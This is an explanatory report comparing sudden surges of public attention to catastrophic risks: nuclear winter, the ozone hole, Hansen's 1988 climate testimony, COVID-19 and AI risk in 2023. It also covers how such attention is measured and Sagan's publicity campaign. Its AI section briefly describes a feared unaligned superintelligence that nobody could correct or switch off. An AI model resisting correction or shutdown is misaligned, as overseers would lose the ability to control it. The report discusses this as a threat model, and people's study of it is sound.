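# Sudden surges of attention to catastrophic risks: AI in 2023 compared with nuclear winter, the ozone hole, Hansen's climate testimony and COVID-19

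## The five episodes in outline

Scientists and officials warn of catastrophes all the time, and most of their warnings stay for years in journals and specialist meetings. A few get wide attention within weeks or months, as newspapers put them on the front page, legislators hold hearings and heads of government take a position. Why do some warnings suddenly get this attention, and what remains afterwards?

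Attention to catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) surged in 2023. The company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of AI. In between, the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe spread from a small research community to the news and diplomacy. This report compares that surge with four earlier episodes: nuclear winter in 1983, the ozone hole in 1985, the climate testimony of the NASA scientist James Hansen in 1988, and the first months of COVID-19 in 2020. The episodes differ widely in their science, and most of all in how much of the harm anyone had seen when the warnings drew attention.

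### Nuclear winter, 1983

In the autumn of 1983 five American scientists argued that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, and that most people who survived the explosions would then starve. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, put the case to the public on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. The technical paper followed in *Science* on 23 December, a sequence that Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) also records. The study is usually called TTAPS, from the surname initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan.

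Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983), published in *Parade*, describes two kinds of explosion that produce the particles. Explosions at ground level, for instance on missile silos, throw up more than 100,000 tons of fine soil per megaton of yield (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Explosions in the air above cities start fires, which produce smoke. The smoke absorbs sunlight, warms, and rises to altitudes where it can drift for weeks. According to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Winter*, west-to-east winds then spread it into a belt around the hemisphere. The sun now heats the smoke instead of the ground. Sagan and his colleagues had seen something similar on Mars, where the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in late 1971 during a global dust storm and recorded warm air above an unusually cold surface. They had also tested their method on volcanic eruptions, and it gave roughly the cooling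 that others had measured, generally a fraction of a degree.

Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could reduce average light to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. *Parade* gave its readers only the colder figure. A more startling result was that about 100 megatons over major cities, less than one percent of the arsenals of the day, might be enough to cause months of frost. The paper's abstract describes the results as "necessarily imprecise". Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It*, add that the modelling seemed primitive even then, and that researchers still dispute how much a limited war would cool the planet.

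### The ozone hole, 1985

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Ozone is a three-atom form of oxygen. About 90 percent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 kilometres up, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Sagan noted that the whole ozone layer would be only 3 millimetres thick if brought down to sea level. Yet it stops all of the sun's most energetic ultraviolet light and most of the next band, UV-B. NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?* reports that more UV-B at the surface causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and damages crops and single-celled organisms.

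Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle and also lets them survive for decades in the air. Eventually they drift up to where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

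Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a summary from Columbia University.

*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported measurements from Halley, a British station in Antarctica. Researchers had inferred from simple computer models that ozone would change little for at least another decade. But by 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. "Hole" is a loose word for this severe thinning. Satellites soon showed that it covered some 20 million square kilometres.

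The cause of the ozone loss was still a hypothesis in May 1985. Farman and colleagues suspected that extreme cold made Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine, and they proposed a mechanism involving nitrogen oxides. Work over the next few years established the now accepted explanation. In the polar winter, the stratosphere cools below −78 °C and clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from CFCs into an active form, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring.

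### Hansen's testimony, 1988

On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Much of the United States was in a drought and heat wave at the time. The feared disruption would unfold over decades, with more droughts and heat waves, shifting crop zones and rising seas.

The greenhouse effect is old and natural. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which re-emits the energy as infrared heat. Carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb part of that heat and send some of it back down, which keeps the surface warmer than it would otherwise be. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide and strengthens the effect. The Associated Press (1988), reporting on the hearing, put the carbon dioxide concentration at 25 percent above its presumed level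 in 1790. CFCs also trap heat, so they figure in both the ozone and climate episodes.

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told the senators that the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980, and that a rise of that size had roughly a 1 percent probability of arising by chance. His much-repeated "99 percent" therefore referred to the warming being a real trend. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" about its cause but gave no number. He argued that the size of the warming matched the models and that its pattern was beginning to match as well, since the stratosphere seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed, which a brighter sun would not produce. The Associated Press conflated the two claims and reported that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance of being wrong in blaming man-made gases.

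Hansen said that no one could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, but that the odds had changed. He defined a "hot" summer as one as warm as the warmest third of summers between 1950 and 1980. By that definition, the chance of a hot summer in Washington had been 33 percent, and his model projected that it would rise to between 55 and 70 percent in the 1990s.

### COVID-19, 2020

COVID-19 came to international notice on 31 December 2019, as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The cause was a coronavirus new to humans. It spreads in droplets and fine particles that infected people breathe out, often before they feel ill, and in early 2020 almost nobody had immunity to it. Each infected person could infect several more, so cases in an unprepared city doubled within days. People feared the disease, and they also feared that hospitals would fill up and leave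 patients with other illnesses untreated.

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over COVID-19. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all the world's states, define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The head of the WHO declares one after consulting a committee of outside experts, and can then issue recommendations but not orders. In 2020 this was the highest level of alert in the Regulations. Many people thought the emergency began when the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, but that description had no legal effect.

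### Artificial intelligence, 2023

Catastrophic risk from AI means the possibility that AI systems cause deaths on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or leave people permanently unable to control their own future. One route is misuse, such as using a capable system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Another is loss of control. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data and reinforce the outputs they want, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what it will aim at in a new situation. Researchers call a system "aligned" if its aims fit human interests. The fear is that somebody will build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that is not aligned, and that nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off.

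In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and experts, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. By the end of May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the current methods, had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*, counted over 300 signatories that day, including Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Altman, the head of OpenAI.

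These people disagreed among themselves. Hinton had declined to sign the March letter because he thought a pause was unrealistic while the United States and China were competing. He told *The Washington Post* that superintelligence might be only 20 years away. Other experts objected to the emphasis on extinction, arguing that misinformation and bias were already doing damage. Some suspected company heads of talking about extinction to draw attention away from that damage.

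### Forecast, measured or felt

| Risk | Date of the surge | Who raised the alarm | Harm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | From October 1983 | Carl Sagan and his four TTAPS co-authors | Forecast |
| Loss of stratospheric ozone | From May 1985 | Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin | Ozone loss measured; most damage to health forecast |
| Climate change | From June 1988 | James Hansen | Warming measured; most damage forecast |
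| COVID-19 | January to March 2020 | Doctors in Wuhan, then the WHO and national health authorities | Already felt |
| Catastrophic risk from AI | November 2022 to November 2023 | AI researchers and heads of AI companies | Forecast |

On the evidence available in 2023, AI most resembles nuclear winter. Sagan admitted that nobody can run the experiment with a nuclear war, and he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it is more cautious to assume that things will turn out better than calculated or worse. Supporters of the AI warnings could ask the same question, but they had less to calculate with. TTAPS gave figures for explosive yield, temperature and the length of the darkness, using a method its authors had tried on volcanoes, while the one-sentence AI statement of 30 May 2023 gave no mechanism or numbers.

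### The experts who came earlier

In all five cases, specialists had worked on the danger for some time before the surge, from about a year to several decades.

It was shortest for nuclear winter. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce enormous amounts of smoke. Sagan credited them with spurring on his group, which had been thinking mostly about dust. Luis and Walter Alvarez had prepared the ground in 1980, when they proposed that an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs by filling the stratosphere with dust and cutting off the sunlight.

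For ozone the gap was eleven years. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the chlorine reactions in 1974 and estimated that the two main CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Their calculation covered only reactions between gases, so it left out the cloud surfaces on which the Antarctic losses turned out to depend. Shanklin recalls that people were already worried about spray cans when he joined the British Antarctic Survey in the late 1970s. He thought the worry was unfounded and compared old and new ozone readings for an open day, expecting them to match.

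Climate research went back much further. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius described the basic principle of man-made warming in 1896, and he later told general readers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by 4 °C. The reference point for Hansen's generation was the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report after Jule Charney, who chaired the group that wrote it. Its estimate for a doubling was close to 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C. Observations over the following four decades fit a value of about 2.5 °C, according to The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*. *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008), from the congressional Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, described the subject as confined mainly to scientific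 journals before Hansen testified, although the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had run a cover story in 1978 arguing that mankind was warming the Earth.

Warnings of a pandemic were almost routine by 2020. One of the last came in September 2019, months before COVID-19 emerged. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, wrote that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory pathogen.

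People speculated about the dangers of AI long before the technology existed. Beard and Bronson trace the first mention of self-improving machines causing human extinction to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would need it to remain docile enough to stay under their control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the problem, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. By then a few research institutes were working on it, although nobody had built such a machine.

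## What a sudden surge of attention is and how it can be measured

A surge of attention is a rise in news coverage, internet searches or official debate about one risk to several times its earlier level within weeks or months. The first warning does not mark the start of a surge, because experts had written about all five dangers before the wider public took notice. The definition concerns only the amount of attention. Coverage may be sceptical, and people may read a lot about a danger without becoming more afraid of it.

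Attention differs from concern, which is how worried people say they are when surveyed about a named risk. It also differs from salience, which is how readily people name an issue as important without prompting, and from a place on the government's agenda, which an issue has once officials spend time on it. Researchers can measure these separately. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) used front-page stories in *The New York Times* to measure news coverage, answers to an open survey question to measure salience among the public, and hearings in Congress to measure the government's agenda.

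### Worried when asked

Concern about a risk can be widespread while its salience is low, as with AI in the United States. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that AI was developing too fast. The polling company Gallup instead asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its closest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Less than half a percent of respondents gave an answer in that category in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1 percent did (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership.

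The two surveys are almost three months apart, so opinion may have shifted. But older issues show the same gap within a single month. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 64 percent of US adults called the federal budget deficit a very big problem and 49 percent said the same of gun violence. That month, 2 percent of Gallup's respondents named the deficit or the federal debt, and less than half a percent named guns.

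A prompted question reminds people of the issue and lets them agree that it matters without choosing it over others, as an open question requires. Results also depend on how many answers people can give. When AP-NORC (2025) let people name up to five issues for the government to work on, 12 percent mentioned the environment, down from 21 percent a year earlier. Gallup's category for the environment, pollution and climate change never rose above 1 percent in the first seven months of 2026. The questions were also worded differently, so allowing five answers explains only part of the difference.

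Concern also changes proportionally less than attention. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That is a large change for a survey, but a rise of only about a third. News coverage can grow tenfold, while a worry that half the population already holds can at most double.

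### Why attention rises and falls

The best-known account comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who wrote soon after the first Earth Day and wondered how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly follows a regular cycle of interest and boredom, rather than changes in real conditions. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

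1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** People suddenly notice the problem, often after a dramatic event, and feel confident that society can solve it.
3. **Realising the cost.** They learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would hurt groups that benefit from the way things are.
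4. **Gradual decline.** Some people lose heart, others feel threatened or bored, and usually another issue is reaching its own moment of discovery.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets only occasional bursts of interest.

The last stage differs from the one before discovery. Downs remarked that the institutions and programmes people create while interest is high almost always persist, and often still have some effect after the public has turned to other things. He also thought that an issue that had been through the cycle could regain attention more easily. If he was right, even a brief surge can have lasting effects. But he was making an observation about American politics and did not test it on a set of cases.

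Downs also did not expect every problem to follow the cycle. He had in mind domestic problems that most people do not suffer much from themselves, and so stop thinking about unless the news keeps reminding them. COVID-19 fits that description badly. He also believed that conditions were usually worse before the public discovered a problem than afterwards, which does not apply to nuclear winter because nobody had suffered one at either point.

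The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, since a front page has room for only so many stories and a committee has time for only so many hearings. Success in one arena helps a problem in another, because hearings make news and news coverage prompts hearings. Problems also need fresh drama to keep their place. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the model that describes a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive through the work of professionals and activists, and most stay on the margins.

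Downs attributed much of the decline in attention to discouragement and boredom. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, an issue can lose its place while people still care about it, because something more dramatic arrives. Their model therefore implies that a surge should end sooner when a big rival story breaks. A single case will rarely show which explanation is right, because public boredom and new rival stories tend to occur together.

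### When coverage becomes a storm

Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two Faces of Media Attention*, set a numerical threshold for the news. They defined a "media storm" by three conditions:

- coverage of the topic rises by at least 150 percent on the previous week, which means to two and a half times its level;
- the topic takes up at least 20 percent of the front page;
- the heavy coverage lasts for at least a week.

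They identified 112 storms on the front page of *The New York Times* between 1996 and 2006, including those about the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. The paper printed about 54 front-page stories a week in those years, so a topic needed roughly eleven of them to qualify as a storm.

Walgrave and Boydstun, writing later with Hardy and Rens Vliegenthart, conceded that the thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary", but used them to test whether storms matter to politicians. In their data, each additional story about a topic was associated with a larger increase in congressional hearings during a storm than outside one. They did not claim that coverage acts independently of the events behind it, and their tests suggested that news and hearings influenced each other, with news having the stronger effect. They also left out defence and international affairs, so the result does not directly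 apply to subjects like nuclear winter.

*When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) explains that researchers use "media hype" for coverage that feeds on itself, while "media storm" leaves the cause open. This gives "storm" an advantage, because calling the AI coverage of 2023 a "hype" assumes that it grew by feeding on itself.

A surge of attention is a looser concept than a media storm. It can build over months, appear in searches or official debate, and take up less than a fifth of a front page. COVID-19 easily passed the stricter test for a media storm in March 2020. The other four probably did not, at least not for long, because a forecast of harm rarely leads to eleven front-page stories in a week.

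### The measures and their faults

Newspaper archives are the most useful source for a comparison because they cover all five episodes. A researcher chooses search terms and counts the articles that contain them each week or month. The choice of terms can determine the result. The phrase "nuclear winter" was new to the public in 1983, so a search for it finds almost no earlier articles, which makes the rise look almost infinite. The WHO introduced the name "COVID-19" only in February 2020, several weeks into the outbreak. In 1988 many reporters wrote "greenhouse effect" where later reporters would write "climate change".

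Researchers lose further articles when they collect them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched for online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their 40 keywords, picked by hand from lists of frequent phrases, produced 921,057 links. They removed links to sites such as news aggregators and press release distributors, which left 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those articles, because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. A language model classified 67 percent of the downloaded articles as describing some effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. Counting all articles that mention AI therefore overstates attention to its risks, only some of which are catastrophic.

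The number of articles on a topic also rises when a database adds newspapers, even if no editor has become more interested. Dividing that number by the total number of articles in the database from the same period corrects for most of this.

Vanderbilt University has recorded the evening news of the main American television networks since 1968 and written a summary of each item. Researchers can add up the minutes of airtime on a topic, which gives more weight to a long report than to a brief mention. A search of the summaries can miss a passing remark because they are not full transcripts. A minute of evening news also reached a much larger share of the public in 1983 than in 2023.

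Google Trends records what people search for, which is closer to public interest than what editors choose to publish. Its data begin in 2004, so it can't measure the three episodes of the 1980s. Instead of publishing the number of searches, Google calculates a term's share of all searches in a given place and rescales the results so that the highest point in the chosen period equals 100. A value of 50 means half the peak share, and the same week gets a lower value if the user picks a period with a higher peak. The data also don't show why people searched. Someone who searched for "ChatGPT" in 2023 may have been worried about extinction but more likely wanted to use it for a task such as writing an essay.

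Surveys ask people directly, but pollsters often write a prompted question about a topic only once it is in the news, so the first reading comes after attention has begun to rise and there is no earlier one to compare it with. Gallup's open question goes back much further, but its broad categories and samples of around a thousand people make it very hard to detect an issue that one person in two hundred would name.

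### How to compute a rise and a decline

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a narrow search for a newly discovered risk, and a broad search for the wider subject it belongs to, find these numbers of articles over ten weeks:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 42 | 35 | 22 |
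| Broad search | 49 | 51 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 110 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 62 |

In the narrow search, the old level, B, is the average of the four weeks before the rise, which is 10 articles a week. The peak, P, is 70 articles in week 6. The size of the rise is P/B = 70/10 = 7, so coverage grew to seven times its old level.

The halfway point between the peak and the old level is (P + B)/2 = (70 + 10)/2 = 40 articles. Coverage was above 40 in week 8 and below it in week 9, so it took three weeks from the peak to fall halfway back. Using half of the peak, 35 articles, would be a different test because it doesn't subtract the articles that newspapers would have printed anyway.

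The broad search finds 40 additional articles every week. Its old level is 50 and its peak is 110, so the same event raises coverage to only 2.2 times the old level. The halfway point moves up to 80, and coverage still falls below it in week 9. A steady background makes a surge look smaller but does not change how long it takes to fade. In real data the background is seldom steady, and a second event may push coverage up again before it falls to the halfway point.

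### How well the five cases fit

COVID-19 meets the definition on every measure, although the earlier level of attention was zero because the disease did not exist. Hansen's testimony is nearly as clear a case. Reporters had used the phrase "greenhouse effect" before June 1988, so there is an earlier level to compare with, but anyone counting articles has to separate climate change from ordinary news about that summer's drought. The AI surge of 2023 also qualifies if the search is narrow enough to exclude product launches and share prices. Official debate is easier to count than press coverage. Governments that had hardly discussed catastrophic AI risk in public were meeting about it within a year.

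Nuclear winter is harder to classify, because it drew attention when fear of nuclear war was already widespread. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. Three weeks after Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, a huge American audience watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. A search for "nuclear winter" would resemble the narrow series above and a search for "nuclear war" the broad one, except that the film would have raised the broad count too. Attention to the climatic effects of nuclear war did surge, but the fear of nuclear war itself predated the work of Sagan and his colleagues.

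The ozone hole fits the idea of a sudden surge least well. Coverage rose only gradually after the paper was published in May 1985. CFCs had also drawn a surge of attention in the mid-1970s, after Molina and Rowland published their calculation and people began to worry about spray cans. Later coverage may therefore show a steep rise when compared with 1984 but a small one, or none, when compared with 1975. Downs's remark about issues that win back attention suits this history, since many readers already knew that spray cans might harm the ozone layer. The ozone hole is best treated as a slow second surge of attention to an old danger, which makes it weak evidence for what a sudden surge can do.

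## Warnings that scientists brought to the public: nuclear winter in 1983 and Hansen's testimony in 1988

A trigger is an event or announcement without which attention to a risk would probably not have risen when it did. The obvious candidates in 1983 and 1988 are public warnings by scientists, meaning scientific claims that they timed and worded for people who would never read the papers behind them. Such claims need not be new. Crutzen and Birks described the smoke that a nuclear war would produce in a 1982 paper, and Hansen warned Congress in 1986 and 1987, but neither warning started a surge. The question is how much presentation added to the later surges, and how much circumstances did.

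### From a war to a temperature

Researchers can't test nuclear winter by experiment, so they break the problem into steps and calculate each from theory or comparable cases. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) lists five steps: the war scenario, the fires and their fuel, the smoke, its rise into the atmosphere, and its circulation around the globe. Each step depends on the one before, so an error in the fuel estimate also affects the temperature estimate.

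The TTAPS group began with several dozen imagined wars. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, tabulated five of them:

| Scenario | Yield (megatons) | Share exploded at ground level | Share on cities and industry | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 57% | 20% | 10,400 |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 50% | 0% | 2,250 |
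| Cities only | 100 | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Military targets only, severe | 5,000 | 100% | 0% | 700 |
| Military targets and cities, severe | 10,000 | 63% | 15% | 16,160 |

For the two "severe" wars, the group chose less favourable but still plausible values for quantities it did not know. For example, it assumed that each megaton would lift 150,000 tons of very fine dust into the upper atmosphere, six times as much as in the milder attack on military targets. The baseline scenario used well under half of the American and Soviet arsenals, which Sagan put at 13,000 megatons.

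Next came the fires. The group estimated the smoke by multiplying four quantities:

smoke = area set on fire × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke

In the baseline scenario, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burn. Fires consume 10 grams of material per square centimetre, or 1.2 billion tons in all, and 1.1 percent of that rises as smoke, which gives about 13 million tons. The suburbs produce far more smoke, about 124 million tons, because 230,000 square kilometres burn there, with 1.5 grams of material consumed per square centimetre and 3.6 percent of it rising as smoke. The libertarian magazine Reason, which ran a hostile critique in 1985, gives the baseline total as 225 million tons of smoke, so the rest presumably came from fires outside built-up areas, such as forests.

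Rain soon washes smoke particles out of the lower atmosphere, but those in the stratosphere can remain for a year or so. The group assumed that 5 percent of urban fires would turn into firestorms, whose updraughts would carry smoke as high as 19 kilometres.

The smoke then blocks the sun. The soot in it absorbs sunlight, whereas ordinary dust mostly scatters it, which is why burning cities matter more for the early cold than craters do. The share of light that passes straight through an absorbing layer is

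T = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. At τ = 3, about 5 percent gets through when the sun is directly above. The TTAPS baseline was about that dark.

Finally, the group calculated temperatures with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column in which conditions vary only with height. In the baseline case, the average temperature over land away from the coasts fell to −23 °C after three weeks and took about three months to rise back above freezing. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan compared this with the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which cooled the globe by only about 1 °C. The frosts of the following year were so hard that people remembered 1816 as the year without a summer.

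The attack on cities alone produced two months of frost with a fiftieth of the baseline's explosive power. It could do so partly because it still involved 1,000 explosions over cities, compared with roughly 2,000 in the baseline, according to Reason magazine. The group had also assumed that more of the burned material in inner cities would rise as smoke. Sagan's notes to the table give 3.3 percent for the small war, three times the share in the baseline. The magazine's critic added that the group had doubled the fuel as well, although Sagan's notes give 10 grams per square centimetre for inner cities in both cases. The small war, which used the more pessimistic smoke figure, was the most alarming result for policy, since no arms treaty then under discussion would have cut arsenals to anything near 100 megatons.

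### Where the calculation was weak

Critics immediately attacked the one-dimensional model. The group had spread the smoke evenly over the whole Northern Hemisphere and had it all appear on the first day of the war. Real smoke would be patchy and would let through more light. Reason's critic was right that an even layer is the darkest arrangement possible. If an even layer has an optical depth of 3, 5 percent of the light passes. If the same smoke is distributed so that half of the area has an optical depth of 5 and the other half 1, the two halves let through 0.7 and 37 percent, an average of about 19 percent.

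Sagan had admitted much of this in *Foreign Affairs*. Preliminary estimates suggested that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, to perhaps 30 °C instead of 40. He left this correction out to keep a margin of safety, and mentioned other errors that made the estimated cooling too small. The group had assumed that rain would clean the whole lower atmosphere, though its upper part might be very dry. Sun-warmed smoke above cold ground would also make the air so stable that particles would sink more slowly.

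Other researchers soon replaced the single-column model with three-dimensional ones. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* reported a simulation in which smoke over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere was held at an optical depth of 3 for one to three weeks. Temperatures in continental interiors could still drop well below freezing within days, in any season. This supported TTAPS on how the atmosphere would respond to smoke, but not on how much smoke there would be, because the researchers had assumed the amount.

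The amount of smoke was the less certain number. Craig Chandler, an expert on forest fires, thought the group had overestimated smoke from wildfires by a factor of two or more, partly because northern forests hardly burn for much of the year. Some weapons specialists, including the Defense Nuclear Agency, thought the estimate of total smoke might be ten times too high. With the formula above, a tenth of the smoke reduces the optical depth from 3 to 0.3 and lets through 74 percent of the light instead of 5 percent. An error that large is quite possible when multiplying four uncertain quantities, and it would mean a dim, cool season instead of a catastrophe.

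Scientists also questioned how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out. The plumes from the firebombing of Dresden and Hamburg in the Second World War had stayed below 10 kilometres. Joyce Penner of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons research centre, simulated a one-megaton explosion and found that half the smoke that reached the stratosphere fell back quickly. She estimated that the rest carried almost three times the moisture needed to make rain.

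Sagan could more easily answer the objection that the nuclear powers had already exploded hundreds of megatons in tests with no visible effect on the climate. He replied that they had spread the tests over many years and held them over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where there was nothing to burn.

In *Climate and Smoke*, a later reappraisal, Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues described their 1983 figures as first-order estimates. Scouras and colleagues still considered the science unsettled in 2024. For the surge of 1983, it matters more that Sagan knew the main weaknesses when he went to the public. He discussed them over several pages in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Parade* he mentioned that winds would thin the smoke and that something important might be missing, but he gave no range for the temperature.

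### Sagan's campaign

Preparations began half a year before the public heard about the findings. From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine them. That month, the organisers of a planned public conference hired the public relations agency Porter & Novelli. According to *Reason*, the agency's chairman, Jack Porter, later told a newsletter for science writers that the campaign had cost $100,000. His staff tried to place the story with *Parade* and with Phil Donahue's television talk show.

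Three of the five authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared annoying the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that Pollack called Sagan, who talked the director out of his objections. The same article cites David Grinspoon, who knew all five men, as saying that Sagan did little of the science himself. His colleagues needed his fame to help the paper withstand the controversy they expected.

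The term "nuclear winter" may have come from official nervousness. According to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of an online history by the American Institute of Physics, the authors were not allowed to put "nuclear war" in their title, so one of them came up with "nuclear winter" instead. Consistent with this account, *Parade* still listed the forthcoming paper as "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War" in October, but the version in *Science* two months later had "nuclear winter" in its title.

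The public part took eight weeks:

- **30 October:** Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, which reached more than 10 million Americans. The cover showed a half-darkened Earth flecked with snow and asked whether nuclear war would be the end of the world.
- **31 October and 1 November:** Scientists presented the findings at a conference in Washington, and a satellite link let them discuss the results with Soviet colleagues in Moscow.
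- **20 November:** The ABC network broadcast *The Day After*.
- **23 December:** *Science* published the TTAPS paper.

The link to Moscow mattered because Americans could less easily dismiss the result as an argument for disarming one side if Soviet scientists accepted it too. Sagan thanked several Soviet scientists for independent calculations that confirmed it. But the Pentagon complained in 1985 that the Soviets merely repeated American analysis and used it for propaganda.

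The timing was also lucky. In the week before *Parade* came out, a bomb killed American marines in Beirut and the United States invaded Grenada. Porter at first thought these stories would compete with nuclear winter. But the government restricted reporting from Grenada, so journalists ran out of material and came home looking for another subject. Porter also thought the fighting had made nuclear winter seem more dramatic. Although this is a publicist's account of his own success, it suggests a qualification to Hilgartner and Bosk's model: a rival story may help if it concerns a related fear and ends quickly.

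About 100 million people watched *The Day After*. It shows firestorms, fallout and the collapse of medical care, but not the cold of a nuclear winter. ABC had filmed it in 1982, before the TTAPS results existed. After the broadcast, Sagan joined a live studio discussion and told viewers that a real war would be worse because of nuclear winter. His audience was far larger than *Parade*'s and had just watched a two-hour film about nuclear war.

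That makes it hard to credit the surge to the campaign alone. The best evidence that the campaign mattered is that Crutzen and Birks had published the essential idea about smoke a year earlier, amid much the same fear of war, and had reached mostly specialists. The comparison is imperfect, because they had not calculated how cold it would get, and "temperatures of −25 °C" makes better news than "less sunlight". This suggests that Sagan's group turned a technical idea into a public one, and that the film and the existing fear of war gave it a much larger audience than the group could have bought for $100,000.

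### Publicity before publication

Opponents also attacked the order of events. *Reason*'s critic thought a paid campaign before a study had appeared resembled stock-market manipulation more than honest inquiry. *Science* published the study 54 days after the *Parade* article, and until then an outside scientist who doubted the figure of −25 °C had no published paper in which to check it.

Sagan had already given his answer in the *Parade* article, where he wrote that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results. In *Foreign Affairs* he added that half a dozen calculations had confirmed them and that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had reached similar conclusions.

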